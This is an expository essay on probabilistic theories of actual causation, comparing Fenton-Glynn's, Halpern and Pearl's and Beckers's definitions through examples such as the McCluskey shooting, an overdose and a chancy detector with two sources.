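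One drawback of the 2011 analysis is that it assumes causes come before their effects. Another is that it faces Lewis's objection about causes that were bound to happen. Glynn replies to the objection that there may be genuine chances in a deterministic world, and that conditional probability need not be defined as a ratio. He is less confident about trumping. To count the major's order as a cause, he would hold fixed that the major gave some order or other, and he has qualms about using that fact.

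### Two doses rather than none

Until now every variable has had two values, so each cause has had only one alternative. Suppose that a patient has a 0.1 chance of recovery with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose, and 0.5 with two, which is an overdose. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. It is hard to say whether the two doses caused the recovery, because they made it more likely than no dose would have but less likely than one dose would have.

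The definition as stated counts the two doses as a cause of the recovery, because it requires only that some alternative would have given the effect a lower chance, and taking no dose would have. Fenton-Glynn therefore adopts the view, defended earlier by Hitchcock and Schaffer, that causal claims are contrastive. A complete claim says that X = x rather than X = x′ caused the effect, and PC2 must hold for that particular x′. Taking two doses rather than none caused the recovery, because it raised the chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.5, but taking two rather than one did not, because it lowered the chance from 0.9 to 0.5. People hesitate over the claim that taking two doses caused the recovery because they don't know which alternative to compare it with.

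Sometimes the effect also needs a contrast. Suppose that without medicine the patient has a 0.1 chance of not recovering, 0.1 of recovering quickly and 0.8 of recovering slowly, while with one dose the chances are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. The doctor gives nothing and the patient recovers slowly. Withholding the dose caused a slow recovery rather than a quick one, but not a slow recovery rather than none, since the chance of no recovery was the same either way. To get this result, Fenton-Glynn adds the condition that the alternative cause must raise the chance of the alternative effect.

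Contrasts also help with direct causes that lower the chance of their effects. Once the lead-210 atom had decayed to bismuth, it had a five in ten million chance of becoming thallium, whereas if it had decayed to mercury, it would have been certain to. So decaying to bismuth rather than mercury did not cause the thallium, but decaying to bismuth rather than remaining lead did, because an atom that was still lead could not have become thallium at the next moment.

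In 2011 Glynn had kept the simple causal claim and attributed the hesitation about it to the way people talk. In his example, the chance of recovery is 0.9 with a high dose, 0.4 with a low dose and 0.1 with none. The doctor, equally likely to choose any of the three, gives the low dose. The other two options average a 0.5 chance, so the low dose lowers the chance of recovery. But given that the doctor does not give the high dose, the low dose raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.4. He concludes that the low dose was a cause of the recovery and that the patient also recovered despite it, though it sounds odd to say both at once. The contrastive version is clearer because it specifies the comparison that makes each remark true.

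### Leaving out Turk's shot

Suppose we remove the variable for Turk's shot from the model and leave the other chances as they are. If Sonny does not shoot, McCluskey's chance of dying is still 0.81 with Barzini's order and about 0 without it. But no variable now stands between Barzini's order and the death, so there is nothing to put back under condition (b), and the order counts as a cause. Corleone's order also counts, because it would have raised the chance from 0 to 0.45 if Barzini had given no order. The smaller model is incomplete but accurate, and it makes both dons responsible.

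The deterministic version fails in the same way. Without T, the equation for the death becomes D = max(S, B). Setting S to 0 makes the death depend on Barzini's order, and the model has no variable between B and D to show that his process never finished.

In *Probabilistic Actual Causation*, Fenton-Glynn answers that an event is a cause, without qualification, if it is a cause in at least one appropriate model. In an appropriate model, each variable's values must exclude one another and cover the possibilities, and different variables must not be logically connected. The values must represent reasonably natural states of affairs, and the model must not include possibilities too remote to take seriously. The model must also be stable, meaning that any event that is a cause in it is also a cause in every richer model that meets the other conditions. The model without Turk's shot is unstable,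 because Barzini no longer counts as a cause once the shot is added.

He argues that adding variables cannot overturn a true cause in this way. If an added variable belongs to the process that led to the effect, its actual value will keep the chance of the effect above what it would be without the cause. If it doesn't, one can hold it at its actual value, and the earlier comparison stands.

Stability is a better reply than it may look, because it favors the richer model without specifying which event was the backup. But a lot depends on the right variable being available. Suppose we model Beebee's case of the poisoned soup and the poisoned coffee with variables for the two poisonings, the coin toss that decides which one the victim has, and the death. Poisoning the soup raises the chance of death from 0.5 to 1. The chance is still 1 when we add that the toss selected the coffee, because the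 coffee is poisoned. So poisoning the soup counts as a cause, even though the model includes the toss that kept the victim from eating it. To avoid this result, we need a variable for whether the victim ate the soup. If we hold that at "no" and leave the toss alone, the chance of death goes back to 0.5.

The definition depends just as much on the ban on remote possibilities. With no leaf disease about, the sprayed plant that recovered would have been safer without the weedkiller. But the definition lets W take values it did not actually have, so we can suppose that the disease was present. Spraying then raises the plant's chance of survival, because a plant without leaves can't catch the disease, and so the spraying counts as a cause of survival even though the disease was absent. To avoid this, one must say that an outbreak was too remote to consider. Fenton-Glynn concedes that this makes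 the notion of an appropriate model vague and partly subjective, but replies that the deterministic theories, and older theories that use no models, need the same restriction. The comparison is fair, but the restriction means that the chances and the laws alone do not settle what caused what.

### Whether interventions presuppose causation

A definition of causation that uses interventions may be circular if an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, one that comes from outside the system, and classes theories that define causation through interventions as non-reductive.

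Fenton-Glynn distinguishes two ways of understanding the models. On the view of Hitchcock and the philosopher James Woodward, a model summarizes counterfactuals that are true independently of it. If small miracles of Lewis's kind make those counterfactuals true, the definition could reduce causation to non-causal facts, but it would also face the problem of which worlds are closest when the laws are chancy. If Woodward's interventions make them true, the definition could not reduce causation in this way, because he defines interventions in causal terms. On Pearl's view, a model represents causal mechanisms, and an intervention is local surgery on a mechanism, so the model already includes causal facts of one sort.

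Fenton-Glynn does not choose. He thinks that a definition can be illuminating without being reductive, following Woodward, who argued that the circularity in his own account is not vicious. This seems right here. One can know how likely Turk is to shoot if Sonny does not, and how likely McCluskey is to die if Turk shoots, without knowing who killed McCluskey. The definition lets one use those probabilities to work out who did. It will disappoint only someone who hoped, as Lewis did, to explain causation by counterfactuals alone.

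The 2011 analysis was meant to satisfy that hope, using probabilities and times instead of counterfactuals. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that probabilistic theories of causation cannot satisfactorily explain why scientists' techniques for inferring causes from data succeed. This objection is a bigger problem for theories that reduce causation to probabilities than for a definition that takes the results of interventions as given.

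### Switches

Because the definition agrees with Halpern and Pearl's when every chance is 0 or 1, it also inherits the problems with theirs. In *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models*, Beckers and Vennekens report that the Halpern–Pearl solution has difficulty with some examples of switching and early preemption.

Suppose flipping a switch sends a train along the left-hand track instead of the right, and either track gives it a 0.9 chance of reaching the station. The flip makes no difference to the chance of arrival. But if we hold fixed that the train is not on the right-hand track, the flip raises that chance from 0 to 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 when we add that the train is on the left. The flip therefore counts as a cause of the train's arrival, which few people would say.

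But Corleone's order can have the same structure. Suppose Sonny always obeys, Turk always shoots if Sonny does not, and each has a 0.9 chance of killing. The order then corresponds to the flip, and the two gunmen correspond to the tracks. Any definition that uses only the variables and their chances therefore cannot count the order as a cause without also counting the flip. Halpern responded by adding information about what is normal. Fenton-Glynn thinks this remedy could probably carry over to probabilistic cases, since how often something happens is one measure of how normal it is. He leaves it out because Halpern, and later Blanchard and Schaffer, came to doubt that it was needed. Andreas and Guenther, who drop the test of dependence, say their analysis captures more cases than any account that looks for dependence under contingencies.

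## Treating chance as hidden conditions or as bare possibility

Fenton-Glynn handles chance by comparing probabilities within the definition of a cause. Others keep probabilities out of the definition. Halpern and Pearl use their deterministic definition and attach the probabilities to unknown background conditions. Sander Beckers considers only which outcomes were possible, not how probable they were.

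### Unknown background conditions

Suppose that when Sonny disobeys, something in his circumstances, such as nerves or traffic, makes him do so. Let s₁ be 1 if he would shoot when ordered to, and let s₂ be 1 if his shot would kill. Let t₁ and t₂ be the same for Turk, given an order and an opportunity. The hidden variables s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂ are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, respectively. Their values and the orders together determine everything else.

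- S = min(C, s₁)
- T = min(B, 1 − S, t₁)
- D = max(min(S, s₂), min(T, t₂))

Once the hidden variables have fixed values, the model is deterministic, so the Halpern–Pearl definition applies. Suppose an investigator knows only that both dons gave their orders and McCluskey died. Either Sonny killed him, which had a probability of 0.45, or Sonny did not shoot and Turk killed him, which had a probability of 0.081. Corleone's order is the actual cause in the first case, and Barzini's is in the second. So the probability that Corleone's order was an actual cause is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.081), or about 0.85, and the probability for Barzini's order is about 0.15.

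Pearl and Halpern (in *Actual Causality*, 2016) both calculate probabilities of causation by averaging definite verdicts over unknown conditions. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), describe the result as "a probabilistic envelope around the same binary kernel". The 0.85 is how confident the investigator should be that Corleone's order was a cause, not how much the order contributed. If the investigator learns that Sonny fired the fatal shot, Corleone's figure rises to 1 and Barzini's falls to 0.

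Pearl also uses a different measure, the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers 2026) follows Jin Tian and Pearl in defining it as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. McCluskey would have lived without Corleone's order only if Sonny killed him and Turk would have failed if given the opportunity. Turk had a 0.19 chance of failing, so the probability of necessity is 0.45 × 0.19 ÷ 0.531, or about 0.16. Barzini's order was necessary exactly when Turk killed McCluskey, so its probability of necessity is again 0.15.

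| What the investigator knows, besides the orders and the death | Corleone's order: actual cause | Corleone's order: necessary | Barzini's order: actual cause | Barzini's order: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sonny fired the fatal shot | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Turk fired the fatal shot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The measures differ because, when we suppose that Corleone gave no order, the probability of necessity takes Turk's response into account, while the Halpern–Pearl definition holds Turk's inaction fixed. A better backup therefore lowers the probability that the order was necessary. If Turk never failed, that probability would be zero even for an investigator who had watched Sonny fire the fatal shot. The measure is useful for judging whether stopping Corleone would have saved McCluskey. But it is the simple counterfactual test with probabilities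 added, so it fails in cases of preemption, as that test does.

### From a verdict to a score

Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a bank that checks the credit scores of men only and rejects everyone else without a check. The bank rejects a loan application from Alice, who has bad credit. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man, because it would then have checked her credit, and if she had had good credit, because it would not have looked. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender caused the rejection and her credit did not.

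On Halpern's current definition, it is enough that some selection of variables, held at their actual values, makes the effect depend on the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues instead take a weighted average over selections. They also average over alternative values of the candidate cause and combine two questions: whether the outcome would have changed if the candidate had been different, and whether it would have persisted if the candidate had stayed the same.

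For example, take the question about change alone and suppose that Sonny killed McCluskey. Without Corleone's order, McCluskey would have lived with probability 1 if Turk's inaction is held fixed, and 0.19 if Turk is allowed to respond. Weighting the two cases equally gives an average of about 0.6. The average for Barzini's order is 0, because Sonny's shot kills McCluskey in both cases.

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Their main aim is practical. The number of selections an exact search must check grows exponentially, and in their tests the search ran out of time at 17 variables. By sampling selections instead, they reached somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 variables they still identified the right cause 85 per cent of the time. The drawback is that a rare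 selection that reveals a real cause can get lost among the many that do not.

The weights also let the score reflect how ordinary the circumstances were. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another, the match falls two hundred feet away and sets light to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. Some selection makes dropping the match a cause in both cases, but an analyst can give the squirrel's detour little weight and so assign less responsibility. That seems sensible for responsibility, but it means the analyst chooses part of the score. Giving three-quarters of the weight to holding Turk's inaction fixed would raise Corleone's score from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the killing would be the same.

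### What Turk would have done

The variable t₁ represents what Turk would have done with an opportunity he never got. If his behaviour is genuinely a matter of chance, it is hard to see what could determine its value.

This objection matters little for the two orders. If Sonny killed McCluskey, Corleone's order is an actual cause whatever values Turk's variables have. Even the probability of necessity can be calculated without those values. In Watson and Beckers's chancy models, a process keeps its actual outcome in the counterfactual situation if its inputs are the same, and otherwise its outcome has the chances that the new inputs give it. This again gives 0.16 for Corleone's order, but the 0.19 is now Turk's chance of failing instead of the probability of an unknown fact.

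The objection matters more when there is no separate backup event to hold fixed. Suppose an atom has an 88 per cent chance of decaying within the hour if bombarded and a 3 per cent chance otherwise, and it decays after bombardment. In a deterministic model with hidden conditions, the bombardment caused the decay only if the atom would not have decayed anyway. That condition relies on the kind of hidden fact that Lewis refused to accept.

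Anyone who believes in such facts must also accept that experiments may not reveal how often they hold. Watson and Beckers discuss a trial in which 49 per cent of treated patients recover and 21 per cent of untreated ones do. Out of a hundred patients, hidden conditions would make 49 recover with treatment and 21 without it. If all 21 are among the 49, the treatment was necessary for 28 of the 49 recoveries, or 57 per cent. If the two groups do not overlap, it was necessary for all 49. The trial cannot narrow this range, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

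If recovery is irreducibly chancy and the model omits no common cause of treatment and recovery, Watson and Beckers's rule gives a single probability of necessity. It is 0.79, because a patient who recovered with treatment would have had a 79 per cent chance of not recovering without it. But they also prove that if there may be unknown common causes, chancy models allow exactly the same combinations of outcomes as deterministic ones. The probability of necessity can then again be placed only within a range, unless one adds further assumptions.

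The single figure is also odd when a drug is useless. Suppose the chance of recovery is one half with or without the drug. The probability that the drug was necessary for a given patient's recovery is then also one half, since the patient had an even chance of not recovering without it. By the same reasoning, Watson and Beckers find a positive probability of harm for a useless treatment, which here is a quarter. These figures mostly measure how much recovery depends on chance, so they are poor evidence that the drug did anything.

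### Would it or wouldn't it?

Whether there is a fact about what the atom would have done depends on conditional excluded middle. This is the principle that, for any supposition and any outcome, either the outcome would have occurred if the supposition had been true, or it would not have. Lewis rejects it. In his view, if the atom might have decayed without the bombardment and might not have, then it is false that it would have decayed and also false that it would not have.

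Defenders of the principle point to ordinary judgments. Most people would say there is a one-half probability that a fair coin nobody tossed would have landed heads if tossed. If Lewis is right, they should say zero, because it is false that the coin would have landed heads.

Lewis's side can use the word "might" to argue against conditional excluded middle. Lewis takes "the coin might have landed heads" to deny "the coin would not have landed heads". If conditional excluded middle holds, denying that the coin would not have landed heads amounts to affirming that it would have. "Might have" and "would have" would then mean the same, which is plainly wrong. Defenders of the principle therefore have to understand "might" differently, and Stalnaker takes it to concern what is possible as far as the speaker knows.

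The dispute affects what counts as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines actual cause in a way that works with Lewis's ranking of worlds or with Stalnaker's, on which exactly one world is closest. Roughly, one truth is a cause of another if, holding some further truth fixed, the second would have been false had the first been false. For the atom there is no useful further truth to hold fixed. On Lewis's ranking, the atom decays in some of the closest worlds without bombardment, so the bombardment was not a cause. On Stalnaker's, the bombardment was a cause if the atom stays intact in the one closest world without it. But Stalnaker leaves open which world that is, so it would be indeterminate whether the bombardment caused the decay.

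Both answers are hard to accept when the bombardment raised the chance of decay from 3 per cent to 88. Believers in hidden facts can at least say that the bombardment almost certainly caused the decay. But hidden facts raise particular problems in quantum physics, which has the best candidates for genuine chance. Lewis could see no difference between definite results for measurements that nobody made and the "hidden variables" that physicists had long discussed. Bell's theorem shows that, on natural assumptions, such results cannot all agree with quantum mechanics unless a measurement can affect distant results.

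### Chance in a deterministic world

If the world is deterministic, the hidden conditions need no special defence. They are details of the past too small for anyone to discover, such as the exact state of Turk's brain. Lewis calls the chance in such a world counterfeit.

Glynn and Briggs think that deterministic chance can be genuine. Suppose that small details of the past had already settled that the counter would register fourteen clicks. On their view, turning the dial still raised the genuine chance of an explosion from 0.5 per cent to 88 per cent. Yet the bomb would have exploded on the low setting too. A theory based on raising chances therefore counts the turn as a cause, while one based on hidden conditions doesn't, and defenders of deterministic chance have to decide which to follow. In this case it seems more natural to say that the turn wasn't a cause. But that answer assumes that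 whatever kept the dial on low would have left those small details undisturbed, which may be false if the clicks depend on very fine details.

Beckers argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) that hidden variables are still often unrealistic. Pearl assumes that adding variables can make any probabilistic model deterministic, but Beckers replies that even simple cases produce models that can't be made deterministic with realistic variables alone. "Turk would shoot if he had the opportunity" looks like a poor candidate for a realistic variable, because it doesn't describe any particular event or state of affairs, and it's unclear what it would mean to change it without changing something else.

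### Equations that allow several values

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops two assumptions of the deterministic models: that a variable's inputs fix a single value for it, and that an intervention leads to a single counterfactual world. If we treat Fenton-Glynn's negligible chances as zero, the two orders have these equations.

- S can be 0 or 1 if C = 1, and is 0 if C = 0.
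- T can be 0 or 1 if B = 1 and S = 0, and is 0 otherwise.
- D can be 0 or 1 if S = 1 or T = 1, and is 0 otherwise.

To evaluate a counterfactual, Beckers first refines the equations to reflect what actually happened, then intervenes. Sonny received the order and shot, so in the refined model he shoots whenever he receives the order. Similarly, McCluskey dies whenever Sonny shoots and Turk does not. For other inputs, the equations allow the same values as before.

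This rule supports the judgments that Lewis had to resist. A coin's fall does not depend on whether anyone bets on it, so the result carries over, and someone who turned down the winning bet would have won. Likewise, there would still have been fourteen clicks if nobody had turned the dial. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which develops a rival theory, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's than its own are, because Beckers's concern worlds that differ from the actual one only in making the supposition true. Unlike Lewis, Beckers can let later events carry over, because the model already specifies what depends on what.

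In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) then defines counterfactual dependence by what might have happened. An actual event depends on a second event if, when the second is changed, the refined model allows at least one outcome in which the first does not occur. In a deterministic model only one outcome is possible, so "might not have occurred" amounts to "would not have occurred".

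Dependence of this kind cannot handle the case where Suzy and Billy are both certain to hit an intact bottle, because Billy's rock would have been sure to break it without Suzy's throw. For such cases Beckers uses structural simplification, which removes one variable's direct influence on another. The second variable's equation then allows every value it could have given for any value of the removed input. The simplification is legitimate only if the first variable has no indirect influence on the second and the remaining inputs, at their actual values, still guarantee the actual result. An event is an actual cause of another if the second depends on it in the original model or in some simplification.

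If we remove the influence of Billy's hit on the bottle, Suzy's hit still guarantees the shattering, so the removal is legitimate. But under the simplified equation, the bottle may either shatter or survive if Suzy's rock does not hit. Without her throw, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the shattering does not depend on it in the original model and his throw has no influence on the bottle in any simplification.

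Beckers defends this definition by its use in learning about causes, not by intuitions about cases. Investigators usually settle on the simplest model that fits their data, but the data may be incomplete. In that case, simplified models with fewer influences and more possibilities could still be right, though they are less plausible. A claim of actual causation is useful because it can rule out all of these simplified models.

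If the throws are chancy, Suzy's throw needs no simplification, because Billy might have missed. Beckers recommends an equation that allows her rock to hit or miss if she throws. The alternative, adding a hidden variable for whether she is accurate, had caused trouble for his earlier definition. In a case where Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle, including that variable made the definition count her failure to throw as a cause.

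Corleone's order also counts as a cause without simplification. Had he not given it, Sonny would not have shot, Turk might have missed his chance or his target, and McCluskey might have lived. Barzini's order does not count as a cause. Had he not given it, Sonny would still have shot and Turk would still not have, as actually happened, so McCluskey would still have died. The only simplification the rules allow removes the influence of Barzini's order on Turk. The definition also gives the right verdicts when Turk is the killer, and when neither man shoots and McCluskey has a heart attack, provided the last equation allows a death without a shot.

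### When remote possibilities count

Fenton-Glynn called some chances in the example negligible, not zero, such as the chance that Turk shoots without an order or that he shoots even though Sonny already has. If the equations allow for these chances, Barzini's order now counts as a cause of McCluskey's death. Without the order, Turk might still have shot, and McCluskey would then have faced two shots. Because that differs from what actually happened, the refined equation no longer guarantees his death, and he might have lived if both shots had missed.

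A more detailed model can avoid this. Suppose that we add variables for whether each man's bullet hits McCluskey in the heart, and that such a hit makes death certain. Sonny's hit then still occurs when we suppose that Barzini gave no order, so McCluskey dies whatever Turk does. But if there is any chance of surviving a bullet in the heart, and any chance that Turk fires and hits without an order, Barzini's order counts as a cause again.

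If every equation allows every value, however unlikely, then changing any event gives the next variable inputs that it did not actually have. That variable might then have been different, and so might the one after it. Every event with any line of influence to the effect in the model therefore becomes a cause, including every backup. Such unlikely possibilities are common if quantum mechanics describes genuine chances. Williams points out that he would then have a tiny chance of vanishing while an exact copy of him appeared on Mars, and that similar chances affect almost every routine counterfactual.

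One could treat chances below some threshold as impossible, but that would bring back the vagueness of Lewis's "much less" and leave another problem unsolved. Suppose someone shields the atom, which lowers its chance of decaying from 88 per cent to 3, and it decays anyway. Without the shield it had a 12 per cent chance of staying intact, so Beckers's definition counts the shield as a cause of the decay. When someone turns the bomb's dial down and the bomb explodes anyway, including a variable for the number of clicks gives the right answer, because enough clicks for the low setting are enough for the high one. The atom's decay may involve no such intermediate event. A theory that considers only what is possible cannot distinguish making an event more likely from making it less likely. Beckers intends to extend the definition to models with probabilities, which might allow it to make this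 distinction.

### Two sources and no trace

Suppose a detector has one source on its left and another on its right. Each source has an independent 0.5 chance of setting off the detector within the hour. Nothing passes from either source to the detector, and no record shows which source was at work. The detector goes off. Did the left source set it off, the right one, or both?

Michael Tooley, David Armstrong, John Carroll and, in 1990, James Woodward all held that there can be a fact about this, even though the events, the laws and the chances would be the same whatever the answer. The case has the same structure as Tooley's example of two spells aimed at one prince. Humeans deny that there is such a fact, because they hold that causal facts cannot differ unless something else does, such as the events or the laws. Lewis's complaint about hidden facts also applies here.

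The believers' best argument concerns the chance of the effect. With both sources present, the detector has a 0.75 chance of going off, which is what one would expect if each source independently had a 0.5 chance of setting it off, since the chance that neither works would be 0.25. On this view, the detector can go off in three equally likely ways: the left source works alone, the right source works alone, or both work. If only the left source had been present and the detector had gone off, everyone would agree that the left source was the cause, and it would be odd if adding another source on the far side could change what the left one did. Humeans can reply that the law gives a chance of 0.75 when both sources are present, and that the detector can have this chance without there being two separate triggerings.

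The theories of chancy causation give different answers.

| Theory | What caused the detector to go off? |
|---|---|
| Lewis's comparison of chances | Neither source alone |
| Ramachandran's minimal sets, and Noordhof's definition | Both |
| Fenton-Glynn's definition, with variables only for the sources and the detector | Both |
| Beckers's possibilities | Both |
| Halpern and Pearl's original definition with hidden conditions | The left, the right or both, each with probability one third |
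| Dowe's physical threads | Neither |
| Menzies's intrinsic relation | Possibly just one |

Lewis's theory gives the most surprising result, that neither source was a cause by itself. Without the left source, the chance would have been 0.5 instead of 0.75. Removing one of two equal sources always lowers the chance of the effect by less than half, however weak the sources are, and that is hardly a large factor. There are also no intermediate events to form a chain. Lewis could still say that the two sources together caused the detector to go off, since with neither it would have had no chance of doing so.

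"Both" is a reasonable answer for a Humean, because nothing favours one source over the other. But Noordhof's and Fenton-Glynn's definitions can also give this answer even when there is a trace, as they do for Schaffer's overlapping spells. Glynn's 2011 analysis counts both sources as causes but excludes Morgana's spell, because the queen did not change.

Even so, this makes the cause of the prince's transformation depend on what happened to the queen, not just on what passed between the spells and the prince. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to agree with Tooley that what happened to the queen only reveals which spell worked. Cartwright's plant gives some reason to disagree with him, since whether the weedkiller caused the plant's survival seemed to depend on a disease the plant never caught. But if Tooley is right, no definition of causation in terms of events, laws and chances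 can be complete. A counterfactual theory could capture his distinction only by accepting facts about what each source would have done on its own, which Lewis would not allow.
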